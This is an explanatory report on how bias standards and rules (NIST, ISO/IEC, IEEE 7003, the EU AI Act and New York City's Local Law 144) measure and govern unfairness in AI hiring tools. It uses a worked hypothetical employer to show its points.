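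Some neighbouring items matter as much as MEASURE 2.11. An organisation should document any risk that it will not or cannot measure, so the employer would have to record that it does not know how rejected applicants would have performed. An organisation should also check whether its testers have the independence, resources and incentives to find problems, and measure how many people know about and use its channels for complaints and appeals. If the employer broke those figures down by group, it could find that rejected applicants from group A appeal twice as often as those from group B.

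### The profile for generative AI

A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including "harmful bias and homogenization". Homogenisation means output that is too uniform, such as pictures of chief executives who all look alike. NIST also warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes.

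The hiring tool, which rejects one in three qualified applicants from group B, shows why monocultures matter. Suppose a qualified person from B applies to five employers. If each employer has its own tool with that error rate, and the tools' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the person is (1/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 243. If all five use the same tool and it gives the same result each time, the chance is 1 in 3. Each employer would measure the same true positive rate in both cases, so no employer testing alone would notice the difference.

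The profile has five suggested actions under MEASURE 2.11. The first is to run standard bias benchmarks and document their limits, including whether the model saw the test questions during training. This is the easiest of the five and probably the least informative, because short tests poorly predicted bias in the realistic writing tasks that Lum and colleagues used. The second is more demanding and includes field tests with people from different groups, prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and, where a model's output feeds into a decision such as hiring, the usual fairness metrics for that decision.

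The remaining actions are to consult the communities a system could affect, look for bias in the training and test data, and check how much of the training data is synthetic. The examination of the data includes hate speech filters, which fits the finding by Deas and colleagues that a filter for offensive words removed a large share of text in African American Language.

A separate item, MEASURE 2.13, deals with construct validity. NIST suggests modelling the measurement error in each metric to show that the metric captures the intended concept. For the hiring tool, this would mean estimating how often managers' ratings are wrong. Of the profile's actions, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of the 60 qualified people in B whom managers had marked as unqualified.

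### ISO/IEC TR 24027 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC TR 24027:2021 is a technical report, so it explains bias but sets no requirements. It groups the sources of unwanted bias under human cognition (such as automation bias and confirmation bias), data (such as unrepresentative samples and faulty labels) and engineering decisions (such as the choice of features and algorithm). To measure bias, it uses the table of true and false positives and negatives to derive demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalised odds and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). It then describes ways to treat bias at each stage of the lifecycle.

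TR 24027 treats societal bias as a kind of human cognitive bias, an idea Zajko had objected to in NIST's first draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted TR 24027 unchanged in December 2023, as the catalogue entry for their *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) shows. It remains a technical report in Europe too, and the same bodies have been drafting a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283.

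ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for the organisation rather than for any particular AI system. It specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. This system follows the same cycle of planning, acting, checking the results and improving that ISO uses for quality and information security. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not directly address fairness.

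The standard addresses bias in two places. First, an organisation has to assess the impact of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society, and such an assessment would naturally cover unequal treatment. Second, the organisation selects controls from an annex, including controls on data. The accompanying guidance on data quality recommends considering how bias affects fairness and adjusting the data and model until the organisation judges the result acceptable for the intended use.

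Unlike the other three publications, ISO/IEC 42001 has an established certification system. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), accredited bodies issue certificates that typically last three years, with an audit every year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate shows only that a process has been documented and audited, not that any system is "safe, lawful or fair". A buyer who sees one on a vendor's website could easily mistake it for a statement about the vendor's product.

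### IEEE 7003-2024

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, approved IEEE 7003-2024 in December 2024 and published it in January 2025. It is the only full standard of the four specifically about bias, and IEEE (2025) offers it for free, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 must be bought. Its scope includes choosing data for bias tests, stating the limits within which an algorithm is valid, and preventing users from misreading output, such as by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

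The standard does not aim to remove all bias. In IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, Christopher Clifton, vice chair of the group that wrote the standard, gives the example of a shop that offers credit cards. Its algorithm should be biased against people who cannot repay, and an algorithm with no bias would amount to flipping a coin. Ansgar Koene, a former chair, suggests that bias is probably unwanted if a difference in output does not come from task-relevant differences in the input.

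Someone still has to decide what is relevant. The hiring tool marks people down for gaps in employment, and a manager might believe that a gap shows a lack of commitment. Under Koene's test, the manager at least has to state that belief, and the employer can then check it against the performance of staff who had gaps when they were hired.

An organisation that follows IEEE 7003 records its answers in a bias profile. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), describes the profile as a repository for every decision about bias over the life of a system. The organisation first records the system's purpose, then adds to the profile as it works through four further tasks.

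The organisation first identifies the system's stakeholders, early in development. These include the people who influence the system and the people it affects, so a hiring tool's stakeholders include applicants as well as recruiters.

After identifying its stakeholders, the organisation checks whether its data represent them, especially marginalised groups, and records what it included or left out and why. Starting with stakeholders makes it easier to notice who the data leave out. An employer that first lists the people who might apply for a job will ask who is missing from its personnel records, not just whether the records are accurate.

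The organisation then assesses risk and repeats the assessment at milestones as the system develops. IEEE's working group points out that many organisations test an algorithm during its initial development and never test it again. It wants them to repeat the process regularly, especially while the system is in use, and whenever they move it to a new setting. Depending on the result, they may need to repair the system or stop using it.

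The last task is monitoring for drift, which takes two forms. Data drift is a change in the cases a system receives. If a recession raises the share of applicants with employment gaps from 40% to 55%, an unchanged hiring tool will mark more people down. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the input and the outcome. If the job changes from telephone sales to written advice, the experience that used to predict success may no longer do so. An employer can detect data drift immediately from the applications, but has to see how the people it hired perform before it can detect concept drift.

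### A bias profile for the hiring tool

The table below is a shortened profile that the employer in the hiring example might keep. Its test results come from the two groups of 1,000 applicants in earlier sections, treated here as trial runs before release.

| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Choose applicants to interview. Not for promotion or dismissal. |
| Intended bias | Towards people who would do the job well, as judged by managers' ratings of past staff. |
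| People who influence the tool | The vendor, the personnel manager, the managers who rate staff, and the recruiters. |
| People it affects | All applicants, especially women, members of group B, disabled people and people with employment gaps. |
| Data | Records of 900 men and 100 women. Nothing on people the company never hired. Managers gave men the best assignments, which may have raised men's ratings. |
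| Risk assessment at design | 300 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men have an employment gap. Decision: stop marking applicants down for gaps unless the company can show that gaps predict poor work. |
| Risk assessment before release | Impact ratio of 0.60 for women and 0.50 for group B. True positive rate of 0.80 in A and 0.67 in B, if the ratings are right. Decision: postpone release and give a work trial to 50 rejected applicants from B. |
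| Condition for stopping | If five or more of the 50 do well, the ratings are not a sound standard. Withdraw the tool and return to the design stage. |
| Monitoring | Compare groups every quarter, using a year's data, for both the tool's scores and the recruiters' choices. Check for changes in the applicants and in the job. |
| Responsible person | The head of personnel, who must sign each decision. |

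The profile brings together facts that different people already know. The managers know who got the best assignments, the vendor knows how the tool treats employment gaps, and the personnel department knows how few women the company has hired. Without a shared record, each could reasonably think the tool was sound. The entry on stopping is also useful because the employer wrote it before seeing the results of the work trial, which will make a bad result harder to explain away.

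The profile's value depends on whether the people who fill it in are willing to record problems such as the one with assignments. A personnel manager who had just paid for the tool might prefer to leave that entry out. IEEE describes the standard's processes as "certification-oriented", which suggests that outside assessors could check such entries. However, IEEE's certification programme for AI ethics, CertifAIEd, uses a separate specification on algorithmic bias, which IEEE (2022) issued before IEEE 7003 was finished.

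### What happens to systemic and human bias

The next table compares the documents, with the generative AI profile in its own row. The three middle columns show how far each document's practical provisions cover NIST's three categories of bias.

| Document | Force | Certificate available | Systemic bias | Statistical bias | Human bias | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and Playbook | Voluntary guidance | No | Mostly as a property of data | Fully | Partly | None |
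| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary guidance | No | As a property of data and output | Fully | Under a separate risk | None |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Information only | No | As a kind of human bias | Fully | Yes | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Yes | Only if the impact assessment covers it | Through data quality | Not by name | None |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Voluntary standard | Only under a separate specification | Through the people affected | Through checks on data and drift | Through developers and users | None |

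Statistical bias gets by far the most attention. The introduction to MEASURE 2.11 gives NIST's three categories equal space, and states that systemic bias can be present in an organisation's norms and practices and in the wider society. Only two of the suggested actions mention systemic bias by name, one to look for it in images, text and other complex data, and the other to consider it when deciding what a model should optimise. Neither would change how managers assign work. The closest suggestion is to consider ways of reducing differences caused by past unfair human decisions.

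The actions cover human bias somewhat better. Three deal with it directly: using human-centred design to counter it, looking for habits such as confirmation bias throughout the lifecycle, and having specialists check whether the way output appears on screen misleads people. The last could matter a good deal for the hiring tool, since recruiters may treat a ranked list differently from an unranked one.

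The generative AI profile narrows the meaning of systemic bias further. NIST suggests using benchmarks to "quantify systemic bias" in a model's output, but in SP 1270 the term referred to the rules and practices of institutions, which a benchmark cannot measure. The profile puts automation bias under another of its 12 risks. It also suggests recording when people override a system, but the stated purpose is to find problems with the origin of content. An employer that followed this suggestion exactly would not learn whether recruiters were giving second chances to applicants from one group more often than to those from another.

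IEEE's working group recognises three sources of bias: developers, the system itself and users. Its example of developers' bias is a program that manages workers to maximise their output, regardless of their health. The example treats an employer's priorities, which NIST would probably call systemic, as a developer's choice of what to optimise. An organisation can still record such priorities in the bias profile, because it has to list the system's purpose and the people affected, but there is no separate heading for examining the institution.

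One practical reason for this pattern is that most readers of these documents build, buy or check AI systems. They can rebalance a dataset or redesign a screen, but they seldom have the power to change who gets promoted. NIST's Govern function addresses senior managers, who do have that power, but it covers how they manage AI, not the rest of the company.

### Whether an organisation can comply and change nothing

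None of the documents sets a numerical limit, so an organisation might be able to follow all of them without reducing any disparity. Suppose, for example, that a second employer buys the same hiring tool and doesn't want to change it. It maps the risk to group B, consults some applicants and measures the results. It chooses precision as its main metric, and the gap is zero because precision is 0.80 in both groups. It also decides to accept a difference of up to 0.15 in true positive rates, and the actual difference is 0.13. The employer records all this, appoints someone to monitor the tool, and releases it.

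This employer has carried out the central steps of MEASURE 2.11 and has a bias profile with an entry under every heading. It could probably also obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the auditor would check whether it had a process for assessing risk and followed it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of an unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. But the tool still rejects 40 of the 120 qualified applicants in B. The objection is therefore correct as a matter of logic, because compliance does not guarantee any improvement.

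Defenders of process standards reply that the right limit depends on the context, and they have a good case. In hiring, a false positive means the employer interviews an unsuitable candidate, while in a bail hearing it may put someone in jail, so the two settings need different metrics as well as different limits. Results from Chouldechova and from Kleinberg and colleagues show that equality on every metric is impossible in most real cases, so no standard could require it. Under a single limit on the impact ratio, a tool that made no mistakes could also fail, while an employer could pass by adding names at random.

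NIST notes in a footnote that when the possible harm is a disparity, it can be hard to say which baseline a system should be compared with. Suppose managers used to interview 20% of female applicants and 50% of male applicants, and a tool raises the women's rate to 30%. Women are better off than they were without the tool but still worse off than men, so one employer could call the result progress and another could call it discrimination.

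These are strong reasons against one number for every use. They do not justify letting the organisation that benefits from a tool choose the limit by itself, after seeing the results, and without telling anyone. A standard could leave the number open but require the organisation to set it before testing, have someone independent approve it, and publish it with the reasons. The draft of TS 12791 already includes the first of these requirements. With independent approval, the second employer would have had to defend its limit of 0.15 to somebody with no stake in the tool.

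A standard can also apply to the system instead of the organisation. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, in which an assessor judges the risk of bias, sets thresholds for the chosen metrics and tests the system against them. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* points out that the standard's main drawback is its restriction to tabular data and supervised learning (training on labelled examples). It would cover the hiring tool but not a chatbot that writes references.

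NIST has acknowledged that organisations need help setting limits on risk. In the Roadmap it published alongside the framework, NIST lists guidance on "reasonable risk tolerances" among its priorities for future work. Until that guidance exists, an organisation choosing a limit has little to go on except the law and its competitors' practice.

### Evidence of uptake and effect

Nobody seems to have established whether organisations that adopt these documents end up with less biased systems. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation of the framework, including ways to measure whether it makes systems more trustworthy, to later work. It encourages users to assess whether the framework has helped, but they would be judging their own work. A limited search found no study that measured a disparity before and after an organisation adopted any of the four documents.

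There is also little evidence of how widely organisations have adopted the standards. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. A count of certificates would show only how many organisations had passed an audit of their processes, not what decisions their systems make.

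A good study would be difficult to run. Companies that adopt a standard voluntarily are probably already more careful than others, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the standard's effect. Researchers would need to follow the same companies over time, or find a case where a regulator or a large customer imposed a standard on some companies and not on others. They would also need data on decisions broken down by group, which many companies do not collect.

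There is better evidence that measuring a disparity can lead an organisation to reduce it, at least when outsiders do the measuring. The manufacturer of the health algorithm tested a better label with Obermeyer and colleagues, and the companies named in *Gender Shades* reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women. In both cases, independent researchers chose the metric and published the result. Under the NIST framework, the organisation chooses the metric. NIST suggests sharing information about differences in outcomes but does not specify with whom.

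## How European law relies on bias standards

The frameworks and standards in the previous section have no legal force by themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires checks for bias in "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves most of the detail to European standards.

### What the Act requires on bias

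Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

The current text of Article 10, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires a provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The provider must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative", as free of errors as possible, and suited to the place and setting where people will use the system.

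Article 10 also touches on construct validity. A provider has to state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", so the vendor of the hiring tool would have to write down its assumption that managers' ratings measure ability. But the vendor may not know that managers gave men the best assignments. The employer does know, but Article 10 places no duty on it. The article also names no fairness metric and sets no limit on the difference between groups.

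Article 15 covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hiring tool's vendor could ask employers to interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, so that the records include people the tool would have excluded. A tool that the vendor retrains by hand once a year might not count as continuing to learn, but Article 10 would still apply. It requires providers to look especially for biases where outputs influence future inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and note that researchers had paid little attention to its rules on robustness.

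Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias by name. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act divides responsibility for this unevenly between providers and deployers. For example, the provider of a hiring system can add an on-screen warning, but the employer deploying it decides how many applications a recruiter must review per hour. Awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues followed a biased model's advice despite a warning.

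### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU data protection law can stop an organisation from comparing groups. It forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories. The vendor can therefore compare the tool's 500 men with its 500 women under the ordinary rules, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups A and B.

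The AI Act originally gave one to providers of high-risk systems, in Article 10(5). In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a broader version in a new Article 4a. A provider may process such data only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
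- The provider restricts reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

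The hiring tool would probably meet the first condition, because synthetic applicants cannot show how real members of group B fared. Other conditions may hinder good practice. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the vendor from giving the ethnic data to an independent auditor. Deleting the data protects applicants' privacy but conflicts with the draft of ISO/IEC TS 12791, which advises keeping the data needed to investigate past bias.

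The new article extends the exception to deployers, and to providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. In hiring, the change lets the employer check the tool's scores and also its recruiters' final choices, which are the only place selective adherence appears.

Article 4a states that this extension creates no obligation to look for bias, so an employer that prefers not to know about bias can choose not to use the data. The European Commission wanted to replace "strictly necessary" with a looser test of necessity, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the stricter wording.

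### Later deadlines

The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses such as hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament and Council blame the delay on late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Article 4a applies earlier, so that providers can lawfully test for bias while they prepare.

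According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members of the European Parliament asked for fixed dates to make the timetable predictable. If the standards are late again, the duties will take effect without them unless lawmakers change the Act a second time.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because a vendor that lawfully puts a system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling that model without extra obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 10 for years, while a competitor's tool released a month later would have to comply.

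### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have often put only "essential requirements" into product laws and left the technical detail to standards. The Act follows this model. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write the standards through a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The European Commission described most of the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in February 2026. It runs as follows:

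1. The Commission requests standards for particular parts of the law. It made its first request for AI in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
2. A working group of JTC 21 writes a draft, and Commission officials comment on it.
3. National standards bodies put the draft out for public enquiry, collect comments and vote. Approval requires enough countries in favour, and countries with enough of the population.
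4. The committee deals with the comments. A second, formal vote normally follows.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act and the request.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.

Once a standard has been cited, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and the cited standard is called a harmonised standard. Following it is voluntary, but a provider who does not must demonstrate compliance in some other way, which usually costs more and carries more risk.

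EN 18286, a standard on quality management, shows how the process can go. Its enquiry opened on October 30, 2025, and gave national bodies 12 weeks, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The draft failed the vote and drew 1,288 comments, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee planned a five-day meeting in London in March to settle disputed points. The standard was out by July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity comes with citation, not with publication alone.

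ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to speed up work on the AI standards by letting them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and letting small groups finish delayed drafts. But the decision also gives people outside those groups fewer chances to change the text.

### The draft standard on bias

CEN and CENELEC intend prEN 18283 to support the Act's rules on bias. The draft's title is *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. Work on it began in November 2024. In early 2026 the working group spent three days on it in Delft and aimed to send it to the Commission by June 15, before public enquiry. It was still in development in July.

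DIN, the German standards body, lists an English draft of prEN 18283 dated November 2026 on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The listing gives no closing date for comments, but it suggests that the draft has reached the enquiry stage. The sister draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went to enquiry in May 2026, and DIN's edition of it followed in June. As of December 2026, prEN 18283 is not a finished standard and provides no presumption of conformity.

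EN 18286 was published about nine months after its enquiry began. At that pace, the bias standard would appear around August 2027, leaving the Commission only about four months to assess and cite it before the rules for hiring tools begin to apply. The bias standard could appear sooner if it passes its vote, since EN 18286 failed its own.

The public description of prEN 18283 gives its scope but not its individual requirements. DIN says the document deals with assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* gives the same scope.

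Both kinds of bias belong mainly to the category that NIST calls statistical and computational. The scope does not mention systemic bias, and human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The phrase about unwanted bias could also cause problems. Suppose the employer specifies that the hiring tool should find people whom managers would rate highly. If the managers' ratings are prejudiced, the specification contains the bias, and a provider might argue that the tool is working as intended. The words "in the context of the AI Act" should limit that argument, because a company cannot make illegal discrimination acceptable by writing it into a specification. How far the standard rules the argument out depends on its detailed text.

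CEN and CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The bias standard may take the same approach. If so, it will not set a numerical limit on differences between groups, and each provider will have to choose and justify its own.

### Why Europe did not simply adopt the ISO documents

The Act directs European bodies to take international standards into account, and adopting finished ISO texts would have saved years. CEN and CENELEC did adopt TR 24027 and, in November 2024, ISO/IEC TS 12791, but neither is a full standard.

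ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the Act in purpose. It helps an organisation manage its AI work in line with its own objectives, while the Act protects people from the organisation's systems. If the hiring tool rejects 40 qualified applicants from group B and none of them complains, the employer faces little risk despite the substantial harm to the applicants. CEN and CENELEC state that their risk management draft covers health, safety and fundamental rights and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ETUC reports that Europe may also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but not as a harmonised standard under the Act. The candidate for that is EN 18286.

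Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, add a political reason. ISO needs agreement among countries with different ideas of fairness, and they find that its documents on bias avoid the hardest questions. European bodies can at least start from EU fundamental rights. In January 2025 the Commission drafted new instructions for CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in those rights. The draft also limited references to other standards so that drafters would not adopt ISO material uncritically.

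### Who writes the standards

Critics object that private committees are settling questions about fundamental rights. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that work on AI standards was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The public cannot easily check this because JTC 21 does not publish the affiliations of its participants, 195 of whom were eligible for a survey on inclusiveness in 2025. When the campaign group asked the European Commission for the affiliations, officials replied that they held no documents containing them. Not every leading member works for a company. The convenor of the working group responsible for the bias standard, who wrote *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), is at the University of Bath.

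Taking part requires time as well as expertise. In slides for a seminar that CEN and CENELEC (2026) held in January, ETUC said that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. National bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have enough experts to send one to each of the 34. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but it said this right has "limited teeth". A large technology company can more easily pay employees to attend meetings in several countries.

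The texts also cost money. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists that draft from €173.40, and a Greek catalogue lists the CEN/CENELEC edition of TR 24027 at €75. At DIN's price, a charity would pay €867 for five drafts.

Anyone with a stake in the subject in a member country can comment during the public enquiry without joining a standards body, as ETUC explains. BSI, the British standards body, lets people read and comment on the quality management draft on its page *Artificial intelligence*, which shows 23 comments. According to ETUC, its representatives and those of the consumer organisation ANEC jointly chair the committee's group on inclusiveness. These arrangements let unions and consumer groups raise objections but give them no vote, and the main choices are already in the draft by the time of the enquiry.

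### What the Commission and the courts can correct

The Commission replies that it supervises the process throughout. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have included civil society and small companies. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object to it, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it.

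This supervision is substantial, but it has a limit that matters especially for bias. The European Commission says it cannot interfere in technical content that meets the law's requirements, and calls standardisation "a private, independently operating activity". Article 10 requires only "appropriate" measures. If one draft standard used equal precision as its test of fairness and another used equal true positive rates, officials might find that both meet this requirement.

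Courts provide another check. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their preparation. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, which weakens the complaint that people must pay to read them. But the ruling left open whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants, and the finished text does not show which company argued for a particular clause. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked the Commission to discuss whether it could require more openness during drafting.

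### Whether equality law can become a specification

Even a representative committee would have trouble turning equality law into a specification. EU law forbids indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts judge this case by case, and Europe has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

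A committee might have to choose, for example, between requiring equal precision, which the hiring tool achieves, and requiring equal true positive rates, which it does not. It would have to decide whether the recruiter's interest in a reliable list matters more than a qualified applicant's interest in an equal chance, a question that experts cannot settle by measuring more carefully.

Davis and Schmidt describe the resulting dilemma, in which a standard may be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the many uses of AI and the different values of the societies that use it. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to resolve such questions alone, and the parties involved may disagree too much to reach a real consensus. A committee could avoid the dilemma by only requiring providers to choose and explain their own limits, but this would leave the decision to the company that sells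 the tool.

Providers still need more detail than the phrase "sufficiently representative" gives them. A small vendor cannot tell from it whether records of 900 men and 100 women are acceptable, and without a standard each vendor would have to guess or hire a lawyer. A standard can specify details such as which groups to compare, how to report uncertainty in small samples, and when to repeat a test, without settling what equality means. It can also require a vendor to check its labels against outside evidence, such as a work trial.

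The presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act. An applicant whom the tool rejected could still bring a claim under equality law, and the court would decide whether the employer had justified the disadvantage. This protects the courts' role in principle, but an applicant who never learns how the tool treated other people will find it hard to start a case.

If suitable standards do not arrive, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications". That would make a public institution answerable for the choices, but its officials would still have to choose between precision and true positive rates, or leave that choice to providers.

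## How American governments adopted and withdrew bias rules

The European Union has delayed its rules on bias but kept them. American rules have fared worse. New York City began enforcing a law on audits of hiring tools in 2023, but few employers have published an audit. Colorado's legislature passed a much broader act in 2024 and voted to replace it in 2026, before anyone had enforced it. Meanwhile, the federal government, whose measurement agency wrote SP 1270, has been abandoning disparate impact, the legal doctrine that shaped both laws.

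### What New York City's audit measures

Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city 10 business days before using the tool.

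According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median.

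The law sets no minimum ratio. An audit of the hiring tool would report a ratio of 0.50 for group B, and the employer could post that figure and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

The audit leaves out age and disability. It also does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, since an impact ratio can be calculated without knowing who was qualified. It covers only the tool's output, so it would miss selective adherence by recruiters.

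Another weakness of the scoring rate is that it compares groups only at the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the law's metrics, argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias, because the groups may differ elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

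### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

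An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that nearly all audits reported ratios above 0.80. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one audit contains many ratios. An audit with nine ratios above 0.80 and a tenth at 0.70 still counts among the 53%.

Missing data make the figures less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to estimate race from names and addresses. This avoids estimation errors, but auditors then have to leave applicants with missing data out of the ratios.

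Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* known members of a group, and *x* other applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a fairer tool selects 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 180 of 400 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their ethnicity. If all of them belonged to B, its selection rate could range from 0.36 to 0.56, depending on how many were selected, and its impact ratio from 0.72 to 1.12.

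By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could actually have been below 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which among 1,000 applicants means any group with fewer than 20 members. The rule spares auditors from publishing unreliable figures, but it often excluded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

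Some audits included no real applicants. The city allows "test data" when there are too few records, and has set no requirements for such data. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor gave fictitious applicants random scores, and in another the test data produced equal selection rates for every group, so neither audit measured how the tool treats people.

Real data can also mislead, because an auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Employers set different cut-offs, so a pooled ratio of 0.90 could combine one employer at 0.97 with another at 0.70. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

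### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Those numbers are low for a city where many large companies use hiring software, but the other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs.

Employers have a lot of room to decide whether their tools are covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use the same software, and only one will need an audit. If the employer in the hiring example treated the tool's score as one of three equally weighted factors, it would not need an audit. Yet in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who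 were free to ignore moderately biased advice followed it almost exactly.

Employers may also have a financial reason not to publish. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost much more. Employers with poor results have the strongest motive to withhold them, so the published audits may show better results than the unpublished ones. Nobody can therefore use the published audits to establish whether the law has reduced discrimination.

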